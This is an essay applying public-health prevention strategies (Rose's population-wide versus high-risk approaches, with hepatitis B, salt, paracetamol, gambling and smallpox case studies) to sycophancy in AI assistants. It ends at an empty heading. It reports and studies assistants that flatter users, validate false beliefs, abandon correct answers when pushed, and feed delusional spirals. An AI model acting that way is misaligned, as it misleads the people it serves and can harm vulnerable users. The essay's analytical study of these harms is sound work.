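# Population-wide and high-risk strategies for reducing sycophancy harms in AI assistants

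## What are population-wide and high-risk strategies, and what would each mean for sycophancy?

In AI research, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude may praise a weak business plan, side with the user in a quarrel after hearing only their account, or drop a correct answer because the user objected. Most people who get such replies are not seriously harmed, but a few have been. Anyone trying to prevent that harm must choose whether to focus on making the assistant a little less sycophantic for everyone or on finding and protecting the users most likely to suffer.

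A population-wide strategy lowers exposure or risk for everyone, usually by a small amount per person. A high-risk strategy identifies the people most likely to be harmed and gives them extra protection. Public health researchers have debated the choice between these strategies for forty years. The usual starting point is a lecture by the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, published as *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985).

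### Rose's argument

Rose began with a question that medical students learn to ask: why did this patient get this disease at this time? He thought the question was good but incomplete, because comparing patients with their healthy neighbours can explain why some members of a population fall ill but not why the whole population has a high rate. Middle-aged civil servants in London had much higher blood pressure than Kenyan nomads, yet blood pressure varied about as much within each group, perhaps for the same mainly genetic reasons. A researcher could therefore explain every difference among the civil servants without learning why their blood pressure was higher overall than the nomads'.

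Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic, because only susceptibility would differ between them. Researchers studying AI assistants could make the same mistake. If every popular assistant flatters every user to about the same degree, a study comparing harmed users with unharmed ones might find that loneliness or a history of psychosis predicts harm, but it would miss the contribution of sycophancy. The list of warning signs could be accurate without showing how many cases a less sycophantic assistant would have prevented.

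Rose also pointed out that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk, and he illustrated this with figures on Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, compared with 34.6 per 1,000 for mothers over 45. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%. Rose thought this pattern was common but did not present it as a law. If the risk among younger mothers had been close to zero, a programme for older mothers could have reached nearly all the cases.

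Rose also listed the strengths and weaknesses of each strategy. High-risk prevention suits the person who receives it. A smoker with damaged lungs, for example, has a special reason to stop, which motivates both patient and doctor. In one trial, Rose's team screened some 20,000 London civil servants, picked out about 1,500 smokers with other signs of heart or lung risk, and counselled a random half of them, with excellent results. The strategy also directs limited effort to the people who need it most. If the treatment has dangers, the people exposed to them also have the most to gain.

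But screening costs money, needs repeating, and tends to attract the people who need it least. It leaves the cause of the disease in place, so there are new susceptible people in every generation. It requires individuals to eat, drink or smoke differently from their friends. It also relies on predictions that are usually poor, because most people with risk factors stay well for years and some with normal results fall ill.

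A population-wide strategy targets the cause of a problem, and its potential benefit can be large. Rose calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. Once habits and the food industry have adjusted, nobody has to keep making an effort. The main weakness is what Rose called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits the population may offer little to each person in it. On any given journey, for example, most people who wear a seat belt don't need it. Patients and doctors lose enthusiasm because patients see little benefit and few of them thank their doctors.

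Even a small harm can also outweigh a benefit this small. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about one person in a thousand each year. Rose concluded from such cases that there is some presumption of safety in removing an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco smoke, but none in adding something new to everybody's life, so anyone promoting such an addition must give the public good evidence.

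Even people who accept the arithmetic can find it hard to apply consistently. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who praised population strategies in a talk, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway when the real menace was boy racers. John doubts that this is simply irrational. People have moral reasons both to help those in the greatest danger and to do the most good overall, and there is no guarantee that one policy will do both. A developer might therefore owe something to the few users in grave danger from a sycophantic assistant, even if they account for a small share of the total harm. Rose thought that the two approaches seldom compete, though he gave priority to finding and controlling the causes of a high rate of disease.

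### Universal, selective and indicated prevention

Two strategies are too few for classifying actual programmes. Robert Gordon of the US National Institutes of Health proposed three classes in *An Operational Classification of Disease Prevention* (1983), two years before Rose's paper. Universal measures, such as seat belts and an adequate diet, suit everybody. Selective measures, such as flu vaccination for the elderly and safety goggles for machinists, suit groups at above-average risk that anyone can recognise by age, sex, occupation or another obvious trait. Indicated measures, such as controlling high blood pressure, suit only people in whom an individual examination has found a sign of high risk. Population-wide prevention is universal in Gordon's sense, while high-risk prevention includes both selective and indicated measures.

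The classes differ in their balance of costs and benefits. Gordon observed that an indicated measure is seldom cheap or harmless, because if it were, it would make sense to offer it more widely. The Institute of Medicine's *Reducing Risks for Mental Disorders* (1994) applied the scheme to mental health and described how much cost and risk is acceptable in each class. A universal measure works best when its cost per person and its risk are low. A selective measure can have a moderate cost but should have hardly any ill effects, and an indicated one may be reasonable even if it is expensive and somewhat risky. The Institute also widened "indicated" to include people with early symptoms, whom Gordon had left out. The wider meaning fits AI assistants better, since users are often already in distress when they type something that triggers a safeguard.

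Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, apply the three classes to chatbots that offer mental health support. They note that software offering stress management or general information to everybody probably is not regulated as a medical device, but regulators could treat software that identifies people at risk as one because it may be making a clinical assessment.

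### Better prediction, and who benefits

When Rose wrote, doctors typically prescribed based on a single measurement, such as cholesterol. They have since learned to combine many risk factors. In *Revisiting Rose*, Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006) used a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults to compare three plans over ten years. Lowering everyone's cholesterol by 2% would avert 5,160 deaths from coronary heart disease. Giving statins, which lower cholesterol, to everyone with high cholesterol would avert 15,500. Giving them to people at high overall risk, judged by age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other factors together, would avert 35,800. This last plan would avert more than twice as many deaths as the high-cholesterol plan while treating only slightly more people (12.9% of the population against 11.1%), because it predicts risk better. Over half of Canadian adults had a ten-year risk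 of death below 0.1%, so lowering their risk would avert almost no deaths.

The two statin totals assume that every patient takes the pills. Manuel and colleagues calculated that if only 16% did, the overall-risk plan would save no more lives than the 2% cut in cholesterol, and they did not say which strategy was better. In *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?*, Capewell and Graham (2010) objected that including patients who already had heart disease inflated the statin total, that cholesterol had fallen by 10% to 18% in some populations, and that a population-wide fall also reduces the number of people who need drugs. These are fair objections to the size of the gap, but they don't change the underlying point that the better the prediction, the stronger the case for acting on it.

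The historical record does not settle the matter either. *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality* (Ahmadi and Lanphear, 2022) pooled 22 studies of why deaths from heart disease had fallen, and attributed 48% of the fall to the population strategy and 42% to medical care. The population strategy's share ranged from 19% in Barbados to 73% in Iceland, and in the United States it was slightly smaller than medical care's. The 48% is also a generous estimate, because the underlying model attributes any fall in smoking or blood pressure to the population strategy, even when a family doctor brought it about.

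Other critics worry that a measure aimed at everyone may most help people with the money, time and education to act on it, and so widen the gap between them and everyone else. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, discuss this problem but do not think AI tools tailored to each user will solve it. Such a tool can record that someone lives where alcohol is easy to get but cannot change the supply, so a fact about the neighbourhood becomes part of a personal risk profile.

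Capewell and Graham reply that the problem comes from asking individuals to act. They distinguish "agentic" measures, which depend on each person's knowledge and persistence, from "structural" ones, which change people's surroundings. After folic acid was added to American cereals, social differences in blood folate shrank by 67%, without people having to read any health advice. Screening and prescribing, by contrast, are agentic at every step, from attending the appointment to taking the pill, and better-off patients tend to do better at each step.

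In AI, a less sycophantic default is a structural measure, while a setting that lets users ask for blunter feedback is an agentic one. The people who turn on that setting are probably not the ones who would have been carried away by praise. Unlike in the alcohol case, the company that could screen users for vulnerability also makes the product they are vulnerable to, which favours population-wide action.

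### What sycophancy is and where it comes from

Researchers do not agree on what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds the boundary between sycophancy and ordinary personalisation unclear, and notes that one pair of researchers switched to the term "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of a paper. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy narrowly as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define it more broadly as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. This excludes agreeing with a user who is right. The broader definition is more useful for prevention because people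 can be harmed by a bad decision about a marriage as well as by a wrong fact.

Sycophancy is usually explained by the way developers train language models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then show people pairs of candidate replies and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developers adjust the assistant until it produces replies that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its weakness is that it relies on raters, who, like people generally, favour information that supports what they already believe, as *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains. Validation feels good at the moment of rating whether or not it helps anyone later, so training that rewards approval will also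 reward validation.

However, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues recently graded three collections of human preferences, they found only a weak preference for agreement. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less validating reply from the share in which they preferred the more validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and much of it arose where the user had a valid point. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between rival models' replies, the difference reached 23.4 points for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Raters there favored agreement most in these conversations, where someone else's side of the story was missing.

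Exposure also varies more between users than it does in the twenty-cigarettes comparison. An assistant that remembers a user, for example, may flatter that user more. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

Not all sycophancy comes from rating. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from freshly pretrained to fully finished. Every pretrained model already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question. Giving up a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent at that stage but present in every version that had gone through later training. A developer who fixes only the approval signal would probably leave some sycophancy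 behind.

The harms come in at least three kinds. The most serious is the delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and assistant reinforce a false belief until the user holds it with dangerous confidence. Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom report seeing similar dynamics in British mental health clinics, ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of a model played a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. Each copy's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that a chatbot can express more paranoia in response to a paranoid user, but because no human took part, it doesn't show how often a person would become more paranoid in response to the chatbot.

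Worse social judgement and dependence are less visible harms. A user who hears only agreement about a quarrel has less reason to apologise or to ask how the other person saw it. An AI companion that never objects can also replace people who do. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious users may prefer chatbots because there is no risk of rejection, and that this could slow their recovery.

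Sycophancy can also lead people to make bad decisions based on errors the assistant failed to correct. Yao and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which chat models dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions when the user pushed back, depending on the model and the wording. Someone who argues an assistant into confirming the wrong dose of a medicine leaves with the original mistake and what looks like a second opinion. Anyone can do that in a minute, whereas a delusional spiral takes a long exchange and a receptive user, so the same strategy may not suit both.

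### Sorting the safeguards

To place a safeguard, it helps to ask what has to happen before it changes anything for a user.

| Safeguard | Who gets different treatment | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model to agree less readily | Everyone | Population-wide |
| Changing the default instructions | Everyone | Population-wide |
| A separate mode for minors | Users whom the system takes to be under age | High-risk (selective) |
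| Flagging a conversation for review or crisis help | Users whose messages suggest danger | High-risk (indicated) |
| Rerouting a conversation to a more cautious model | Users whose messages suggest danger | High-risk (indicated) |
| Extra training on relationship advice | Anyone who asks for such advice | Targeting by situation |
| Training the model to respond differently to signs of distress | Users who seem distressed, through a model that everyone shares | Mixed |

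Developers can retrain a model or change its default instructions without knowing anything about individual users. Default instructions are the text a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic, for example, has used them to tell Claude not to open by complimenting the question. When OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o noticeably flattering, exposure to sycophancy fell for all of that model's users.

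Such changes seem to remove an abnormal exposure, and Rose was inclined to presume that measures of this kind are safe. The presumption is weaker here than it is for removing tobacco smoke, because a developer can overshoot and produce an assistant that disputes things the user has got right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this failure inappropriate pushback, and a population-wide measure that overshot would expose every user to it.

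Flagging, rerouting and age-based modes all depend on a judgement about a particular person. OpenAI announced both rerouting for users in acute distress and age prediction for ChatGPT in September 2025. An age-based mode is selective in Gordon's sense, but Gordon was thinking of traits that anyone can see. A company can't see a chatbot user's age, so it has to take the user's word for it or guess from the conversation. This makes a measure that ought to be simple prone to the same errors as screening.

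Targeting by situation means applying a safeguard to a kind of conversation, such as relationship advice, without judging who the user is. Gordon's goggles for machinists are the closest example, because everyone who works at a lathe wears them, whatever the state of their eyes. Similarly, extra training on relationship advice reaches both the contented user with a small grievance and the isolated user about to cut off their family, without labeling either. Misjudging the topic also does little harm, since the worst result is usually a slightly franker answer than the conversation needed.

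A model trained to respond differently to signs of distress is harder to classify as population-wide or high-risk. Every user gets the same changed model, as in a population-wide strategy. But the changed behaviour appears only when the user seems to be in trouble, so in effect the model screens each conversation and treats the cases it finds. This screening still makes errors, but there need not be a separate flag for each detected case, so outsiders may be unable to count how often the model missed someone.

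### Measuring a detector

Four measures describe how well a screen works, and figures that Rose took from a British heart disease project illustrate them. In the project, 4% of the men had a heart attack within five years. This is the base rate, the share of a population that has the condition a detector is meant to find. The strictest screen, which required both risk factors and early signs of poor blood supply to the heart, identified 2% of the men, and this group had 12% of the heart attacks.

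At those rounded percentages, about 400 men in a group of 10,000 will have a heart attack. The screen flags 200 of the group, 48 of whom will have one.

- Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 48 of 400, or 12%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 9,448 of 9,600, or about 98%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 48 of 200, or 24%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.

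A looser screen, which flagged any man with early signs of poor blood supply, caught 41% of the heart attacks. But it flagged 16% of the men, and only about one in ten of them went on to have a heart attack.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If the strict screen were used with the same recall and specificity on a condition a hundred times rarer, affecting 4 people in 10,000, there would be 400 cases among a million people. The screen would find 48 of them but also flag nearly 16,000 people without the condition, so precision would fall from 24% to about 0.3%.

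## When have population-wide measures worked better in public health?

Health authorities have sometimes tried both strategies on the same problem. These cases are a better test of Rose's argument than arithmetic alone, because they show what happens when people miss appointments, hide their habits or don't know they are at risk.

### Hepatitis B in the United States

Hepatitis B is a virus that attacks the liver and spreads through blood, through sex and from mother to child at birth. Most adults who catch it recover, but most infected newborns carry it for life, and some die decades later of cirrhosis or liver cancer. Before a vaccine came into use in 1982, the virus infected an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 Americans a year, about 20,000 of them children, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Achievements in Public Health* (2002).

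At first, the government's advisers recommended the hepatitis B vaccine only for groups at high risk, such as health workers, men who have sex with men, and people who inject drugs. By 1989 it was clear that few people outside the health professions were getting it. Some people in the other high-risk groups didn't think they were at risk. Others hadn't heard of the vaccine or couldn't afford it, and doctors often failed to identify patients who needed it. About 2.5 million people got the vaccine in the 1980s. Health workers made up 80% of them but only 5% of acute hepatitis B cases.

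The infection rate among health workers fell by 95% between 1983 and 1995, to below that of the general population. Their employers knew who they were and what they were exposed to, whereas people who injected drugs had to admit it to a doctor and then, often, find the money.

Testing in pregnancy also shifted from high-risk groups to everyone. From 1984 the advisers wanted doctors to test pregnant women in high-risk groups, so that the babies of infected mothers could get protective injections at birth. Studies soon found that this missed 35% to 65% of infected women, and in 1988 the advisers recommended testing every pregnant woman. By 2000, hospitals surveyed in 14 states had tested 96.5% of pregnant women, and the CDC estimated that infections passed on at birth had fallen by 75% since 1987. This policy combined the two strategies by testing everyone and then giving extra treatment to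 a few. It could work because a blood test identifies an infected woman far more reliably than a guess based on her background.

In 1991 the advisers recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B, and they later added adolescents. Some paediatricians were reluctant, but Congress funded vaccines for eligible children and most states required the vaccine for school entry. Coverage among toddlers rose from 16% in 1993 to 90% in 2000. Fox News' *Sharp decline in hepatitis B among youths*, citing a CDC study, reported that cases among people aged 19 and under fell by 89% between 1990 and 2002, from about 3 per 100,000 to 0.34.

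The effect of universal vaccination on the population as a whole is harder to determine. The CDC estimated that infections at all ages had dropped to 79,000 by 2001, but the first babies covered by the 1991 policy were only about ten by then. *Incidence and Risk Factors for Acute Hepatitis B in the United States* (Goldstein, Alter and colleagues, 2002) found that acute cases in four counties had already fallen by 76% between 1982 and 1998, so other causes must have accounted for much of the decline. The CDC gives part of the credit to safer behaviour during the HIV epidemic. According to an article in The American Prospect, the CDC had estimated that vaccinating only babies would cut incidence by just 2% in the first ten years. The article adds that health agencies would find it easier to raise money for babies than for drug users.

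Meanwhile, adults at high risk remained largely unprotected. When researchers tested young men who have sex with men in seven cities between 1994 and 1998, only 9% showed signs of vaccination. About 56% of adults with acute hepatitis B had previously been in a prison or jail or visited a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, where staff could have offered them the vaccine. Vaccinating infants avoided this problem by protecting people years before they belonged to any risk group.

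Since late 2025 the federal government has tried to move back towards a high-risk strategy. In December 2025 a new panel of advisers voted to stop recommending a dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers had tested negative, and to leave the decision to parents and doctors. The next month the CDC recommended the vaccine only for certain high-risk groups, with other families deciding case by case. The panel had not identified any evidence that the vaccine was harmful, according to CIDRAP's *Study findings support the hepatitis B vaccine birth dose over other strategies*. The CDC argued that testing in pregnancy is highly reliable, so doctors can tell which babies need protection at birth. Nina Masters, a researcher at the health data company Truveta, replied that some women never get a test and that screening is imperfect, as Chatlani (2026) reported in *Newborn vaccination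 rates for hepatitis B drop sharply*.

A federal judge blocked the changes in March 2026, which restored the earlier recommendation while the lawsuit continues (Levin-Scherz, *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*, 2026). In August the White House issued an order that sought to change the childhood vaccine schedule again. The health policy organisation KFF thought the order was unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect, partly because states increasingly set their own policies (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026).

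The share of newborns vaccinated within a day of birth has fallen anyway, from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in the first half of 2026. The decline began in mid-2023, as Masters (2026) points out in *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, so the policy change can't have started it. But among babies of infected mothers, whom every version of the policy was supposed to protect, coverage held at 97% to 98% from 2020 to 2025 and then fell to 93.9% in early 2026. Similarly, when officials postponed the birth dose for low-risk babies in 1999 because of worries about a preservative, some hospitals failed to vaccinate high-risk babies too. A routine that covers everybody seems to protect the people at greatest risk partly because nobody has to remember to treat them differently.

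The benefit to any one low-risk family is tiny. A team led by Massachusetts General Hospital modelled 3.6 million children, about one year's births. CIDRAP reports that the team estimated 255 of them would have chronic infections after 20 years if all babies got the birth dose. The estimate rose to 303 if the babies of uninfected mothers waited two months, and to 467 if the parents of those babies decided case by case with a doctor. The highest figure is 83% above the lowest, but the difference is about one child in 17,000. A parent considering one child's risk could easily see no point in the injection, as Rose's prevention paradox would predict.

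The high-risk strategy failed in the 1980s because the people in danger were hard to identify in time. Universal vaccination was acceptable because the vaccine was safe enough to give to everyone. Users at risk from sycophancy are also hard to identify, since someone developing a delusion rarely says so and may not know it. It's less certain that changing the assistant would be as harmless to everyone else.

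### Salt and the Inter99 trial

Both strategies have been tried against heart disease. Britain cut the salt in everybody's food, while Danish researchers screened individuals and counselled those at high risk.

Britain's salt reduction programme began in 2003. The Food Standards Agency, a government regulator, worked with manufacturers to set salt targets for more than 85 categories of food, and companies gradually changed their recipes. Queen Mary University of London's *Salt reduction will prevent nearly 200000 cases of heart disease* attributes the subsequent fall in salt intake to these new recipes. Processed food supplied about 80% of the salt people ate, so they ate less salt whether or not they were trying to.

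He, Pombo-Rodrigues and MacGregor (2014), in *Salt reduction in England from 2003 to 2011*, tried to measure what this had achieved. Average salt intake, estimated from urine collected over 24 hours from random samples of adults, had fallen from 9.5 to 8.1 grams a day, or 15%. Over the same years, deaths from stroke fell by 42% and deaths from ischaemic heart disease, which results from narrowed coronary arteries, fell by 40%. Smoking and cholesterol had also fallen and medical treatment had improved, so He and colleagues looked separately at people who took no drugs that affect blood pressure. After adjusting for age, income, weight, alcohol and other factors, they found that these people's systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had fallen by 2.7 mm Hg. They concluded that eating less salt was probably the main reason.

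Nobody measured salt and blood pressure in the same people, which weakens the case. He and colleagues had to treat salt as the likely explanation for whatever their other variables left unexplained, and something they hadn't measured could have contributed. Trials of salt reduction also suggest a smaller effect, with each gram less salt a day lowering systolic pressure by about 1 mm Hg. That would account for only around half of the fall in England. He and colleagues reply that most trials lasted a few weeks, whereas the English had eight years to benefit, and that older people respond more strongly. This is plausible, but they had no long trial to confirm it.

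Not everybody accepts that eating less salt saves lives. Medical News Today reported a conflict with a Danish study on that point. MacGregor dismissed the study as methodologically flawed, but he was hardly neutral, having long chaired a campaign for less salt. Even so, the estimate for deaths is fairly modest. He and colleagues calculated that a fall of 2.7 mm Hg in blood pressure would reduce strokes by about 11% and ischaemic heart disease by 6%. If the short trials are a better guide, the figures would be nearer 6% and 3%.

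The Danish trial, Inter99, was much better designed to establish cause and effect. In *Effect of screening and lifestyle counselling on incidence of ischaemic heart disease*, Jørgensen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2014) randomly divided 59,616 people aged 30 to 60 in the suburbs of Copenhagen. They invited 11,629 for screening and left the rest alone, without telling them about the trial. Those who came had blood tests, a physical examination and a computer estimate of their risk. Anyone with an unhealthy lifestyle got individual counselling, and people at high risk could also join six group sessions on smoking or on diet and exercise. Staff invited the high-risk participants back after one and three years, and everyone after five.

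Many participants stopped smoking and improved their diets. Ten years later, however, the people the researchers had invited had about the same rate of ischaemic heart disease as the control group (1.03 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.13). Their death rate was also the same.

One explanation is Rose's point that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. In *Need to combine individual strategies with population-level strategies*, Vinther, Jørgensen and Borglykke (2013) followed 6,784 people from the same project. They found that more than 75% of coronary heart disease cases arose among people with low risk scores and fewer than 10% among those with the highest scores, so a programme confined to the highest-scoring group would miss most future patients.

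But Inter99 included many people besides the top scorers. Its broad criteria put 60% of participants in the high-risk group, and another 10% got counselling for unhealthy habits. The problem was more that the programme relied on people to attend sessions and change their habits. Only 52% of those invited came to the first appointment, and of the 3,642 classed as high risk, fewer than 1,300 attended the first round of group sessions. Jørgensen and colleagues note that people who stay away from such programmes tend to be poorer and less healthy, and that those who come find new habits hard to keep up. Rose had foreseen both problems. Family doctors may also have already been treating many of the people at highest risk in both trial groups.

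The results from the two countries differ less than they seem to. Inter99's confidence interval includes a reduction in heart disease of up to 6%, which is what He and colleagues claim for salt. Inter99 also tested advice and left drug treatment to family doctors, so it provides little evidence about the statin plans that Manuel and colleagues modelled. The salt programme's advantage is that it was structural, in Capewell and Graham's sense, and so reached the whole country with far less effort per person. A less sycophantic default would share that advantage.

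Reducing salt intake in England required continued effort from regulators and manufacturers, though not from shoppers. Rose had hoped that nobody would need to keep making an effort once an industry had adjusted, but Tan reported in *Latest survey reveals that our salt intake has not come down* that intake had not declined for ten years and was still 40% above the recommended maximum. AI developers would have to renew their efforts more often, because sycophancy could return with every new model.

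### Paracetamol packs

Paracetamol (acetaminophen) is a common painkiller that can cause fatal liver damage in an overdose. In September 1998 the British government limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. The reasoning was that many people who poison themselves act on impulse, during a crisis that may soon pass, and use whatever is in the house. A smaller household supply would make some of these overdoses less dangerous. The policy did not depend on predicting who would overdose, which doctors and statistical models do badly.

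Keith Hawton, a psychiatrist at Oxford, and colleagues assessed the results in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths and liver transplant activity in England and Wales* (2013). They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterwards. In the eleven years after pack sizes were reduced, there were 765 fewer suicides and deaths of undetermined intent involving paracetamol than projected, a reduction of about 43%. They found no sign that other kinds of poisoning had increased instead.

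The main dispute is whether these deaths would have fallen anyway. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed studied a shorter period in *Interrupted time-series analysis of regulations to reduce paracetamol (acetaminophen) poisoning* (2007). They found that deaths from other drugs, and suicides by other means, had declined similarly, and saw little evidence that the new packs had made any further difference. Hawton and colleagues later had more years of data, and their estimate changed little when they allowed for the general decline in suicide. Their case is stronger, but the law took effect everywhere on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

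If the limit worked, it did so by making a brief crisis less dangerous, while barely inconveniencing everyone else. The same approach could help a user who asks an assistant late at night to endorse a rash decision and might reconsider by morning. It is less likely to help someone in a delusional spiral, because a belief that has grown over weeks of conversation won't fade overnight.

### Gambling

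Gambling is the closest commercial parallel to AI assistants, because in both cases the company that could screen customers also sells the product that harms them. Britain's best-known population-wide gambling measure came in April 2019, when the government cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals to £2. Customers had been able to stake £100 every 20 seconds on these electronic roulette machines in betting shops. In 2025 the government capped stakes on online slot games at £5 a spin, or £2 for customers under 25.

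A stake limit applies to everybody but mostly affects people who gamble heavily, so it restricts much of the riskiest play without anyone having to assess individual players. Sharpe, Walker and colleagues showed this in *Structural changes to electronic gaming machines as effective harm minimization strategies for non-problem and problem gamblers* (2005). They put altered machines into clubs and hotels in Sydney, some of which accepted at most one Australian dollar per bet instead of ten. Few players ever bet more than a dollar, and those who did were more likely to be problem gamblers. People using the one-dollar machines played for less time and lost less.

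It is harder to say how much harm the British limit prevented. Nobody ran a controlled trial, gamblers could switch to other machines or to gambling on their phones, and the pandemic closed betting shops within a year of the change.

The high-risk alternative is software that looks for signs of trouble in customers' accounts, such as repeated deposits, late-night sessions and attempts to win back losses. The operator can then message or phone the customer, or restrict the account. This can work. In *Reaching out to big losers* (2019), Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues described a randomised trial among the highest-spending 0.5% of customers at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company. Customers who got a phone call about their spending cut their gambling by roughly 30%, while those who weren't contacted hardly changed theirs.

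A state monopoly may be more willing to make such calls than a private firm whose best customers are the ones it ought to discourage. In 2023 the British regulator announced that companies in the William Hill group would pay £19.2 million for failures that included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. The main advantage of a stake limit is that it doesn't depend on the operator's willingness to act against its own interest. AI companies probably have a weaker financial incentive to encourage heavy use, because a heavy user on a flat subscription costs more to serve but pays no more.

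Researchers also disagree about whether most gambling harm falls on problem gamblers. In *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox* (2018), Browne and Rockloff asked 1,524 Australian gamblers about 72 kinds of harm, from having less money to spend to losing a job. They grouped people by their scores on a standard questionnaire about gambling problems and weighted the results to match the population of Victoria. The lower-risk groups together accounted for more cases of most harms than problem gamblers did, including some serious harms such as the end of a relationship. Rose's figures on Down's syndrome show the same pattern. A few rare and severe harms were exceptions in the gambling study.

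Delfabbro and King had already criticised this way of counting in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling* (2017). They argued that many of the harms reported by low-risk gamblers are minor, and that some are the ordinary cost of a hobby. Someone who spends £20 on gambling has £20 less for other things, as does someone who spends it at the cinema. Recording each harm as a yes or no also hides how severe it was and how many others the same person suffered.

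Browne and Rockloff's findings on serious harms answer part of this objection, but the result still depends heavily on which gamblers count as high-risk. In an earlier study of Victoria, Browne and colleagues attributed about 15% of the total harm to problem gamblers, 35% to moderate-risk gamblers and 50% to low-risk ones. A policy aimed only at problem gamblers would miss most of that harm, while one that also covered the moderate-risk group would address half of it. Any estimate of the total harm from sycophancy will similarly depend on how many slightly worse decisions by ordinary users are judged as bad as one delusional spiral.

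## When have high-risk measures worked better in public health?

The campaign against smallpox began with mass vaccination and did better once it concentrated on finding cases and vaccinating their contacts. The opposite happened with hepatitis B in the United States, where health authorities started with people at high risk and had more success when they vaccinated everybody.

### Smallpox in West and Central Africa

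In the 1950s about 50 million people a year caught smallpox. The more severe form killed 16% to 25% of unvaccinated patients, according to *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*. The World Health Organization (WHO) resolved in 1959 to eradicate the disease but made little progress until it expanded the programme in 1966. Planners mainly aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every country, hoping this would leave the virus too few people to infect.

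Mass vaccination succeeded against smallpox in northern countries but not in the places with the most cases. *Smallpox* describes poor health services in Africa and a lack of cold storage for vaccines. But even very high coverage could fail. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that vaccinators had reached more than 95% of the region's 23 million people. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* recounts that over 1,700 people still caught smallpox there that year, nearly all of them people the vaccinators had missed. WHO's experts responded by asking for 100% coverage. Vaccinators trying to record high totals went back repeatedly to schoolchildren, who were easy to reach, and never got to many of the others.

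William Foege, an American missionary doctor in eastern Nigeria, showed another way to stop smallpox. Health workers looked for people with the disease and vaccinated those around them, so that the virus could not spread further. In *Confronting emerging infections*, Foege (1998) recalls that the programme for West and Central Africa had five years to stop transmission in 20 countries and switched to this method after a year and a half. It still reached zero cases on time and under budget.

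Containment was probably so efficient partly because it required finding far fewer people. In Java, the missing 5% came to more than a million people, whereas a containment team would have had to find 1,700 patients and their contacts. Patients were also easy to recognise, because the rash starts on the face and limbs. Symptoms usually took 10 to 14 days to appear, and vaccination in the first few days after exposure can still prevent the disease. A team that arrived promptly could therefore protect people who had already been exposed.

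*Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, a tribute to the leader of the global programme, calls Foege's method vastly better than indiscriminate mass vaccination. But the West African teams had been vaccinating widely for 18 months before the switch, which had probably already slowed the virus. The switch was also partly a change of emphasis. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* states that the 1966 plan had included weekly case reports and vaccination of patients' contacts and neighbours.

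A second eradication campaign, against the cattle disease rinderpest, followed the same course, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Annual mass vaccination had failed in Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination* describes how vaccinators there succeeded within a few years once they concentrated on infected communities. They could do so only because they had good information about where the infection was.

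Sycophancy has no visible sign like the smallpox rash, and it does not spread from person to person. Each smallpox patient could infect others, so vaccinating the people around one patient also prevented later cases. A company that rescues one user from a delusional spiral does not protect the next user, who is talking to the same assistant.

### Screening for aortic aneurysms

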